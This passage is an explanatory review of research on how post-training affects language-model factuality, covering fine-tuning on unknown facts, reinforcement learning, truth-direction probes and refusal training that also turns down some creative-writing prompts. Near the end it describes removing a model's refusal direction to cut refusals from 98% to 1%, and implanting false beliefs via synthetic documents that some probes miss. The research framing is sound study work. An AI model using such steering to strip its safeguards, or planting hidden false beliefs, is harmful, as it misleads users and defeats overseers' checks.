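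Citations can also lead specialists to abandon a correct answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave dermatology questions to 46 physicians, who answered alone and then again after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 cases, the physician had been right and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 of these cases when they saw no support for the system's answer in the cited sources, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source supported it.

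The numbers are small, and the physicians were answering questions themselves rather than rating a chatbot. Their trust in citations was also reasonable on average, because the system was right 92.9% of the time when most physicians saw support in at least one source and 65.8% otherwise.

### Does a rater's state of mind matter?

A rater's judgement may also change over a day or a month. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people under prolonged strain, such as from reading about abuse or self-harm, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional reassurance. If a fraction f of judgements come from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing such an answer by δ, the overall preference shifts by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53% in favour of the reassuring answer. By the RLHF formula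 given earlier, a model that initially gave both answers equally often would then give the reassuring one about 59% of the time at β = 3. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove the shift, because strain always pushes judgements in the same direction.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to test this hypothesis but present no data from raters. Their values of f and δ are illustrations, and the evidence of strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation. Their prediction also concerns reassurance, which may or may not reduce accuracy. The closest observation about accuracy is from the pilot by Huang and colleagues, in which specialists checked the first several claims attentively and then did worse as the session went on. A direct test would need records of individual raters' choices and working conditions over time, which developers do not normally release.

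## Can fine-tuning teach a model new facts, or does it teach the model to guess?

Fine-tuning a model on a correct answer written by a person can make the model less accurate if the answer includes a fact it did not learn in pretraining. Researchers disagree about why. Some think the model learns to state things it has no basis for, and others think learning the new fact interferes with facts the model had already learned.

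### Many exposures or a few examples

Pretraining text repeats a common fact many times and in many wordings. Encyclopedias, travel guides and quizzes all mention that Paris is the capital of France, and each mention moves the model's weights a little towards the same association. In SFT, a contractor writes a fact down once, and training may repeat that answer several times, but always in the same wording. Pretraining also uses far more text than SFT.

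Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stick to What You Know* that SFT is a poor way to teach a model new facts, because a model needs extensive evidence to learn an association reliably. Better options are to continue pretraining on documents that contain the new facts, or to let the model look them up when it answers. Contractors usually add new facts by accident, when they answer from their own knowledge or from a web search.

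### Schulman's argument

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the danger in a 2023 talk at the University of California, Berkeley, which the university released as the Berkeley Talks podcast episode *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Schulman compared a pretrained model to a graph of linked facts. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to turn that graph into answers.

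Suppose the training data contain the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the graph already holds this fact, the model learns to answer questions with facts it has, and gains no new information. Now suppose the data also contain a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo", and the graph holds nothing about that film. In Schulman's view, because the model has no fact to retrieve, it learns to produce something that looks like an answer, and it will do the same for other questions it has no facts about.

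The contractor in this example is correct that the film is called *Solo*, but contractors cannot see which facts a model has. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model is trained on ChatGPT's answers, because ChatGPT has more facts than the small model. To address this, he proposed adding examples that express uncertainty or challenge a false premise, then using reinforcement learning to teach the model when to behave that way.

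### Testing the argument with known and unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested Schulman's conjecture in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first had to find out which facts a base model already had, so they put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S with ten different prompts. For each prompt, they recorded one answer generated by taking the most probable token at every step and 16 answers drawn at random according to the model's probabilities. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the facts into four categories.

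| Category | When the base model gives the correct answer | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | As its top answer, with all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | As its top answer, with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only among the random answers | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
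| Unknown | Never | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions and answers that differed only in the share of unknown facts. They tested it on questions whose answers appeared nowhere in the fine-tuning data. A fall in test accuracy therefore meant the model had become worse at using what it learned in pretraining.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model could reproduce most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy up to that point, but they lowered it later as the model learned them.

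The effect was largest for a model trained only on unknown facts. Its test accuracy fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes, by which time it had learned every example. On highly known facts, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%, so the model got many questions wrong that the base model had reliably answered correctly. Long training alone does not explain the loss, because a model trained for just as long on highly known facts fell only from 40.5% to 40.0%.

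Gekhman and colleagues summarised the results of all their training runs with a linear equation:

test accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the total number of examples, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. Learning known examples raises accuracy about as much as learning unknown examples lowers it. Learning unknown examples also lowered accuracy on kinds of question absent from the fine-tuning data, although the coefficients there were smaller (3.2 for K and −3.0 for U). For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

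Training on maybe-known facts worked best, giving 43.6% accuracy at the best stopping point. Training on highly known facts left the model less able to produce less firmly stored facts. The choice of examples therefore affected how many stored facts the model could produce, so fine-tuning did more than teach the format of an answer.

In a further experiment, the researchers took a set in which half of the examples were unknown and replaced the answer to each unknown example with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions that the model chose to answer rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, and extended training no longer reduced it. But the model now answered only 58.7% of the questions. Across all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, and wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%.

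Fifty passes are far more than developers normally use, and the experiments covered only one model and very short answers. But shorter training can also do damage. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with a birth year, a death year, a subject of study and a university. They taught a small model some of these biographies through extra pretraining, then fine-tuned it on questions for three passes. In some runs, every fine-tuning question about one attribute, such as university, concerned a person whose biography the model had not been taught. Accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people whose biographies it had been taught. Even a few questions about unfamiliar people did severe harm when they were the only questions about an attribute. The harm was milder when some questions about familiar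 people were included.

### Do new facts interfere with old ones?

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) treat a model's loss of known facts as forgetting. They define a hallucination more narrowly than usual, as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Such a loss does not by itself show that the model has learned to guess.

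In their main experiment, they fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tracked its accuracy on other highly known facts. Accuracy peaked at 93% within the first two passes through the data, while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy held steady at about 96%.

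The researchers prevented most of this loss with self-distillation. They trained the model for one pass on known facts and froze a copy of it. They then continued training on all the facts, with a penalty whenever the model's output probabilities moved away from the frozen copy's. RLHF uses the same measure of divergence to keep a model near its starting point. With the penalty, accuracy on the old facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. Fine-tuning can therefore add facts without a large loss of old ones, at least when the facts are short and developers plan for preserving the old ones.

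The losses were smaller on more realistic data. After standard SFT on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below the base model's. With self-distillation it ended 3.1 points above where it had started.

Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for the forgetting. The first is Schulman's, that the model learns a habit of answering whether or not it has the fact. The second is limited capacity, where new facts take up room that old ones needed. The third is interference, where learning a fact about one thing alters what the model produces for similar things.

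Researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had realistic names, such as Bergadena, which combines Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model was taught between a thousand and a million of these facts, and it learned all of them whichever kind of name the places had. With a million realistically named places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With random identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points, however many facts the model learned.

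Schulman's explanation does not fit this result well. Loc_fcfb46ee and Bergadena are both unknown to the model, so both examples train it to name a country without knowing the answer. If the damage came from a general habit of answering without knowledge, both sets should have caused it. Limited capacity does not fit well either, because a million random identifiers should take up at least as much room as a million names. Interference predicts the difference, since only Bergadena resembles a real city name.

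The researchers also made two intermediate kinds by replacing one or two tokens in each name-like name with tokens from random identifiers. They used cosine similarity to measure how closely the base model's internal values for each kind of name matched those for real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of values point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives the results for 10,000 new facts.

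| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simple model of memory explains the pattern. Suppose the network represents each place by a list of numbers, k, and each country by another list, u. Learning that a new place is in country a changes the score of any country y for an old place by about

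η × ⟨u(y), u(a) − ū⟩ × ⟨k(new place), k(old place)⟩

Here η is the size of the training step, ū is the average of the country lists weighted by the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets measure how much two lists overlap. The last factor determines which old facts the new one affects. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the model represents Bergadena and Milan in similar ways. With enough examples like this, "Greece" can overtake "Italy". Teaching it that Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece pushes the model toward "Greece" just as strongly, but has little effect on Milan because the overlap is small. The equation is an idealisation, and the researchers use it to predict which kinds of new fact do more damage, not how much damage they do.

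### What remains of Schulman's account

These experiments explain why a model loses facts it had, but Schulman was mainly concerned with whether a model responds "I don't know" or invents an answer when it lacks the facts. The main experiment's held-out questions were all ones the base model could reliably answer, so the experiment could not detect an increase in invented answers to other questions.

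A habit of guessing might also depend on what a name looks like. A model could learn to guess a country whenever it sees an unfamiliar name that looks like a city's, and treat random identifiers as a separate kind of question. Kaplan and colleagues conclude only that a purely behavioural explanation is hard to reconcile with their results, and they note that the explanations can be true at the same time.

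Other results fit both views. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced unknown answers with "I don't know", longer training no longer caused a drop in accuracy. Schulman's account predicts this because the examples no longer reward guessing, and interference predicts it because the model has no new facts to store. Dang and colleagues found that after training on unknown people, the model gave less weight to the person's name and more to the words around it. A model that names a university because the question asks for one, with little regard for who the person is, is close to guessing. But the weakened attention to names also impaired the model's recall of people it knew. Adding a small number of known examples at the end of training restored much of the attention and accuracy.

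### Matching example answers to what the model can recall

The best evidence for Schulman's view comes from longer answers written by people. Becker and colleagues used 3,468 prompts and answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset written by volunteers. They had another AI model list the factual claims in each answer and write five questions about each claim. They then asked the base model, Qwen3-4B, each question twice. A claim counted as known if the model gave a supporting answer to at least two of the five questions and a contradicting answer to no more than two. About 79% of the claims met this standard, and the base model could not consistently recall the rest.

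The AI model then rewrote each answer without the unknown claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too little remained. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the base model on the original answers and another on the rewritten ones, then had each write biographies of 500 people. An automated checker compared every claim in the biographies with Wikipedia. The counts of unsupported claims below are calculated from the other figures.

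| Biographies of 500 people | Trained on original answers | Trained on rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 4 | 252 |
| Supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Unsupported claims | about 9,000 | about 2,000 |
| Share of claims supported | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Factuality score | 34.1 | 76.4 |

The factuality score, FActScore, is the average share of supported claims per biography. In this study a refusal counts as 100%, so a model that refused every request would score 100. The 252 refusals out of 500 requests therefore contribute about 50 of the 76.4 points. Among the biographies the models wrote, the average rose from about 34 to about 52. Part of that rise comes from the refusals too, because almost all the people the model declined to describe were people about whom the other model had made false claims. Leaving out these harder cases raises the average even if the remaining biographies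 are no better.

The model makes about 7,000 fewer false claims across the 500 requests, but also about 2,500 fewer true ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the answers are used. Someone who checks every claim might prefer the longer answers, but the refusals are safer for someone who doesn't.

The rewritten data also contained many refusals, which the model might have copied. Becker and colleagues therefore made three more versions of the data, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The factual claims in the answers were all known to the base model in the first version, half known in the second, and all unknown in the third. The model trained on the first version refused 214 of the 500 biography requests and had a factuality score of 69.9. The second model refused 13 and scored 38.7, and the third refused 4 and scored 38.4.

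The same 302 refusals taught the model to decline obscure requests only when its other examples contained only facts it could recall. Schulman's argument predicts this, because a model that sees a refusal for one fact it lacks and a confident answer for another has no consistent pattern to learn. Interference may account for some of the lost accuracy, but it does not obviously explain why refusals dropped from 214 to 4. The test covers one small model. The answers with only known claims were also somewhat longer, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of unknown claims. When half the claims were unknown, the harm was nearly as great as when all of them were, which suggests that removing a few unknown claims from a dataset may achieve little.

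The rewritten data also made the model refuse some requests it should have answered. On a test that mixes ordinary questions with unanswerable ones about invented things, it declined 79% of the unanswerable questions, versus 51% for the model trained on the original answers, but a larger share of its refusals were mistaken than of the other model's. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing.

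Later training can have a similar effect without losing as many true claims. Becker and colleagues tested public versions of the open model OLMo 3 7B from successive stages of its training. The model refused 9 of the 500 biography requests after SFT, 200 after DPO and 229 after reinforcement learning. The number of supported claims rose slightly over the same stages, from 4,638 to 4,860. This agrees with Schulman's suggestion that a model can learn when to decline through training after SFT, although the three stages differed in too many ways to show which part of the training was responsible.

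### Training a model on its own answers

A simpler way to avoid unknown facts is to let the base model write the example answers itself. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The base model scored 53.1 for factuality when it wrote biographies after seeing five sample answers, but 44.7 after SFT on human answers from Open Assistant. The researchers then fine-tuned the base model on its own answers to factual questions and on human answers to other prompts, such as requests for stories. This version scored 49.5. It made 19.5 errors per biography, compared with 26.8 for the version trained only on human answers, and gave slightly fewer correct facts.

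In a smaller experiment, the researchers found that training a model on more factual biographies made the ones it wrote less factual. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 a search tool, which raised the factuality score of its biographies from 39.1 to 55.4. They then used these biographies to train the same model to write without the tool. It scored 35.7, compared with 37.9 when trained on biographies it had written without search.

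Preference training widened the gap. When Lin and colleagues used DPO to make the model prefer biographies written with the search tool over its own, its score fell to 23.5. When they compared only the model's own biographies and preferred the more accurate one in each pair, its score rose to 41.6. Training a model to prefer an accurate answer can therefore make it less accurate if it could not have written that answer unaided. Developers generally prefer to collect comparisons on the model's own answers, which avoids this problem.

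The method did not work when Becker and colleagues retested it on the much smaller Qwen3-4B. The factuality score for biographies was 33.4, compared with 34.1 for ordinary SFT. They point out that a base model's own answers also contain false claims, which training may reinforce. A small model probably makes more false claims, which could explain the different result. When they checked the model's answers against Wikipedia and removed unsupported claims before training, the score rose to 39.9.

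### Can reinforcement learning add facts?

In SFT, the answer comes from outside the model, so it can contain a fact the model lacks. Reinforcement learning only reweights answers that the model generates itself. By the formula given earlier, an answer with zero probability stays at zero, whatever its reward.

However, reinforcement learning can make a model much more accurate, because the model can produce many more facts than appear in its top answers. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three models for each correct short answer and gave nothing for a wrong one. They removed every test question that asked about a fact in the training data. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 30.2% to 46.4%. When the model was instead trained with SFT on the correct answers to the same training questions,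 its accuracy was 29.5%. Across three datasets and three models, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by an average of about 27% of its starting value.

Most of the gain came from facts the models could already produce occasionally. Before training, the researchers drew 128 random answers to each test question. Among questions a model initially got wrong, training corrected about 52% of those where the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, but only 6% to 13% of those where it had never appeared. Within 256 tries, the original models could usually produce the facts that the trained models gave on the first try. Training brought no real improvement on SimpleQA, a harder test where the models started at about 5% or less. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) also distinguishes between storing a fact and retrieving it. It used prompts that describe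 how to search stored knowledge without supplying any facts, and traced the gaps in performance to inefficient retrieval.

These results make "unknown" harder to define. Gekhman and colleagues would count a fact as unknown if it never appeared in 170 of the model's answers, but the model may still hold it in a form that is hard to reach. Yang and colleagues found that the most useful training questions were those the model had not answered correctly in 128 tries. Training on these alone gave 83% of the full gain. Over many more tries in training, the model produced some of the correct answers, and the reward made them more likely. Training a model to imitate such a fact may teach it to guess, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens the fact only after the model has produced it unaided.

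Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, worked out how many scored answers this training needs in a simplified mathematical model. If the base model gives the correct answer with probability α, the number grows in proportion to 1/α. If the base model does no better than chance, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. A model with no information about a four-digit code has one chance in 10,000 of producing it, and each further digit divides that chance by ten.

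Feedback on each part of an answer removes this barrier. If the model learns after every digit whether it is right so far, it needs at most ten tries per digit, or 40 in all. Clay and colleagues saw a similar effect on a competition mathematics problem that a model initially solved in about 4% of attempts. Training with a reward only for the correct final answer raised this to 10%. With partial credit for each valid step, it reached 92%. But someone who already knew the solution had to define the steps that earned credit. Reinforcement learning can add a fact in this way, but the fact comes from the reward rather than the model.

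A rater's preference carries much less information. When asked where Benedict is located, PaLM 2-S gave answers that included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the correct answer, Hubbard County. Even a rater who knows the correct answer can only choose between two wrong states when shown two of these. The rater could write the correct answer instead, but that would be an SFT example containing a fact that the model lacks.

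## Does post-training change what a model represents as true, or only what it says?

A false answer that appears after post-training can come from a change in what the network encodes about a fact, or from a change in the readout, the step that turns that information into an answer. Developers can sometimes correct a faulty readout with a few thousand examples, but if the network has lost the fact, they would have to teach it again.

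### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's knowledge and abilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches the model which formats to use when it talks to people.

If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. They took three quarters of the examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves. Crowdworkers then compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, which OpenAI had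 trained with human feedback, in 65%.

The result shows that a few examples can make a base model useful. It is weaker evidence about facts, because the crowdworkers only said which answer they preferred, and raters often miss factual errors. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) also points out that the hypothesis doesn't define "knowledge" or "capabilities". Supporters of the hypothesis cite three observations that may not measure the same thing: a model can be adapted with a few examples, by changing a few of its parameters, or with a good prompt.

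The psychologist Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, objects to the related idea that post-training adds a removable filter to a neutral core. Fine-tuning and RLHF change the same weights that encode the model's knowledge, and the loss of known facts during SFT shows that such changes can do damage. But researchers can't tell from the shared weights alone whether the stored facts or the readout changed, so they have to look inside the network.

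### How a probe finds a truth direction

As a network reads a sentence, each layer computes a list of several thousand numbers for every token. This list is the internal state at that token. To find out whether the states carry information about truth, Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, gave models many simple statements, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and recorded the state at the last token of each prompt. They then computed

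t = average state for true statements − average state for false statements

The list t is called a truth direction. For a new statement with state h, the probe multiplies each number in h by the matching number in t, adds up the products, and converts the sum into a probability with the function σ from the Bradley-Terry model:

probability that the statement is true = σ(h · t)

Suppose each state has only two numbers, and the averages are (1, 0.5) for true statements and (−1, −0.5) for false ones. Then t is (2, 1). A new statement with state (0.5, 1) gets a sum of 2 and a probability of 88%. One with state (−1, 0.2) gets a sum of −1.8 and a probability of 14%.

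If the probe sorts statements on new subjects correctly, the internal states contain information that separates true from false, but the network may not use it. The probe's direction may also track something that only correlates with truth in the training statements, such as whether a city and a country often appear together in text.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) therefore sets four conditions for calling such a representation a belief. It should be accurate, coherent (a sentence and its negation get opposite values), and uniform (the same direction works across subjects), and the model should use it. Neither accuracy nor coherence is sufficient alone.

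### Truth directions before and after post-training

Du and colleagues compared the base model Llama 3.1 8B with two post-trained versions, Meta's final Instruct model and one that had undergone only SFT. They fitted each probe on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. On the Instruct model's states, a probe from the base model did about as well as the Instruct model's own probe. For statements about cities, the base model's probe was 95.9% accurate and the Instruct model's was 94.7% accurate. Across the six sets, the base model's probe ranged from 2.3 points worse to 3.8 points better.

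Adding the direction t to a model's internal state pushed the model towards answering "TRUE", and subtracting it pushed the model towards "FALSE". The base model's direction changed the post-trained models' answers as effectively as their own directions did. Experiments with Mistral 7B gave similar results.

Unlike the truth direction, the refusal direction changed with post-training. The researchers computed it the same way, using harmful and harmless requests. The Instruct model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from its states reduced this to 1%, but removing the base model's left it at 95%. Adding its own direction made the Instruct model refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's made it refuse only 8%. The method can therefore detect a direction that post-training changes, which makes the stability of the truth direction more informative.

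Du and colleagues also looked for where the models store facts. They ran a model on a false statement, replaced one internal state with the corresponding state from a true statement, and checked whether the answer moved towards "TRUE". The positions and layers where this worked were nearly identical before and after post-training, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher. States copied from the base model almost always changed the post-trained model's answer in this way, but states copied in the other direction often did not, which suggests that post-training had also developed some new representations of facts.

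The main probe tests used short, plain statements and had no separate set of negated sentences. A direction that tracked only whether a city and a country belong together would have passed many of these tests.

### Negated statements that base models misjudged

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested negation in six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. One set contained 748 pairs of statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", with one true and one false statement in each pair. Laubrock asked each model whether each statement was true or false and recorded how strongly the model's next-token probabilities favoured one answer over the other.

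To compare these answers with probes, Laubrock used d′ (pronounced "d prime"), a measure of sensitivity from psychology:

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score for "True" than a randomly chosen false one. The function z converts that chance into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. When d′ is 0, the true statement scores higher 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. It scores higher about 76% of the time when d′ is 1 and about 24% of the time when d′ is −1. With 748 pairs, the highest d′ this method can produce is 4.54.

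d′ depends on the order of the scores, so a general bias towards one answer does not affect it. A model that outputs "False" for every statement can still have a high d′ if its scores favour "False" less strongly for true statements than for false ones.

Probes on the base models' internal states perfectly separated true from false negated statements in all six cases. In the final models, the probes scored between 4.31 and 4.54, and the models' answers varied far more than the probe scores did.

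| Model | d′ of answers, base model | After SFT | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | not released | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | not released | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | not released | 4.54 |

The base version of Apertus put the statements in the right order only about 27% of the time, although a simple probe on its internal states could classify every one correctly as true or false. Supervised fine-tuning fully corrected its answers. The figures for the two Gemma base models are less certain, because these models gave most of their probability to words other than "True" and "False".

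Laubrock then fitted a probe on simple statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and applied it to negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probe scored false negated statements higher than true ones on average, with d′ values of −1.28 and −1.43. The direction apparently reflected whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the word "not". After SFT, a probe fitted in the same way scored the true negated statements higher (d′ values of 0.69 and 3.05). A truth direction can therefore stay accurate on simple statements while post-training changes how it applies to negated ones, which the tests by Du and colleagues could not have shown.

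Post-training only slightly changed most models' answers on a set of statements about diverse facts. The base models' answers already scored close to the probes on this set (1.79 versus 2.15 in OLMo 2, for example). SFT thus made the largest difference where a model's internal states contained information that its answers did not reflect.

### Where the repair happens

A probe cannot show whether SFT changed a statement's representation or how the model reads that representation. Laubrock tested this by copying internal states from a post-trained model into its base model at chosen tokens and layers, then measuring how much of the improvement transferred. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, which both have 32 layers, copying the states at the tokens after the statement was enough by layer 16 to repair the base model's answers. These tokens contain the instruction to answer and precede the answer, so the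 result is consistent with SFT changing how the model reads the representation.

At layer 12 of OLMo 2, an earlier layer, however, copying only the states of the statement's own tokens transferred 82% of the improvement. The result was similar when the statement came before the question, so those states could not have depended on the question. SFT therefore changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement. In Apertus and the two Gemma models, the largest share of the improvement transferred by the statement's own states ranged from 19% to 45%.

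### Authorship judgements that became less accurate

Laubrock found that post-training made the same models worse at another kind of judgement, whether a German text came from a person or an AI system. The texts were students' chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries, each with AI-written counterparts. Unlike judging a fact about a city, this task requires no recall, because the evidence for authorship is in the text itself.

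Probes separated the two kinds of text well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chat messages, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies did at least as well, so the probes had probably found ordinary features of vocabulary and style. The models made little use of these features in their own answers and often ordered the texts the wrong way round. Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). For a model that started at chance, that would reduce the share of pairs ordered correctly from 50% to about 40%.

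Answers got worse in 14 of 18 comparisons between a base model and its final version. Gemma 3 12B fell from 1.64 to 0.68 on the textbook summaries, while OLMo 2 rose from −0.07 to 0.28 on the chat messages. Individual results also varied considerably with the wording of the question, but the average decline across three wordings was similar, at 0.29.

Most of the decline came from SFT. On the textbook summaries, d′ for OLMo 2 fell from −0.12 to −0.50 after SFT and ended at −0.44 after preference training and reinforcement learning. There were exceptions, such as one version of OLMo 3 that declined on the chat messages only at the preference stage.

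The superficial alignment hypothesis is only partly right. Probes from the base models worked almost as well on the post-trained models' states for the text itself, but they lost much of their accuracy at the position where the answer forms. Post-training also changed earlier steps of the computation. Laubrock built a hybrid from the first 8 layers of the Apertus base model and the remaining 24 layers of its SFT version. On the textbook summaries, the hybrid scored 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the base model and −0.04 for the SFT model. Changes to the early layers' weights therefore caused much of the SFT model's drop in score, though such hybrids sometimes behave unlike either of the models they are built from.

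### How 2,000 labels changed the answers

The SFT data may explain why truth judgements improved while authorship judgements declined. The data for OLMo 2 contained 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but Laubrock found no request to judge whether a person or an AI system had written a text.

To test whether labels can set the direction of the readout, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 authorship judgements of news articles. One version had correct labels, another had random labels, and a third followed a stereotype by labelling the more formal texts as AI-written, whoever had written them. The table gives the d′ of the resulting answers.

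| Test texts | Random labels | Correct labels | Labels by formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other news articles from the same sources | 0.13 | 4.28 | 0.11 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 |
| Textbook summaries | 0.03 | 1.39 | 0.32 |
| Chat messages | −0.21 | −0.58 | −0.29 |

Training on correct labels for news greatly improved the model's answers about newspaper segments and textbook summaries, but made its answers about chat messages worse than chance. The model's states still contained the relevant information, since a probe fitted on the chat messages scored 1.32 after this training, compared with 1.42 in the base model.

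The model had instead learned from the labels to rely on features that distinguish AI-written news from human-written news, and some of these features indicate the opposite in chat messages. Laubrock confirmed this with a probe fitted on news in the base model. The probe's scores for individual chat messages correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the model trained on correct labels, but at only 0.04 with those of the model trained on random labels.

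The stereotyped labels improved answers only on the textbook summaries, where the AI-written texts were in fact more formal. Raters who share a mistaken rule could likewise make a model more accurate where the rule happens to hold. But the labels in this experiment were direct verdicts, which give a model a clearer signal than a preference between two long answers. The experiment shows that labels can redirect a readout, but it did not reproduce the decline that OLMo 2 showed after its official SFT, so it does not identify what caused that decline.

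### Answers that a model holds but does not give

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much more factual information a model holds than its answers reveal. For each question, they collected correct and incorrect answers and scored a model's knowledge as

K = pairs in which the correct answer ranks above the incorrect one / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

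They computed K from information available outside the model, such as the probability of each answer or the model's verdict when asked whether the answer is true. They then computed K from a probe on the model's internal states. If the probe ranks answers better than every method that uses outside information, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The researchers paired each of two correct answers with each of four incorrect ones. Of the eight pairs, the model's answer probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three, its own verdicts on the answers did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

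Across about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best outside method's. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama 3 8B. For about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

A probe can be used to select the correct answer only if that answer is among the candidates. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to select from 1,000 answers that a model had generated, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. When they added the correct answer wherever it was missing, accuracy reached 32.0%.

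All three models had gone through post-training, and the researchers did not test their base versions. The study therefore shows that a model can hold more information than its answers show, but not that post-training caused the gap. The large difference between Gemma and Llama might come from their pretraining data, their design or their post-training.

### Implanting a false fact

The strongest evidence against the view that later training changes only format would be a model that learns a new false fact and then reasons from it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to produce such a model with synthetic document fine-tuning. They began with a detailed description of a world in which a false claim is true. An AI model then wrote documents set in that world, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3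 70B Instruct on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, using next-token prediction, as in pretraining.

They implanted 24 false facts in this way, normally one per model, and grouped them by plausibility.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held; the strictest probe could not detect it |
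| Plausible earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held; the strictest probe missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held when challenged; the strictest probe detected it |
| Plain contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Brittle; the strictest probe detected it |

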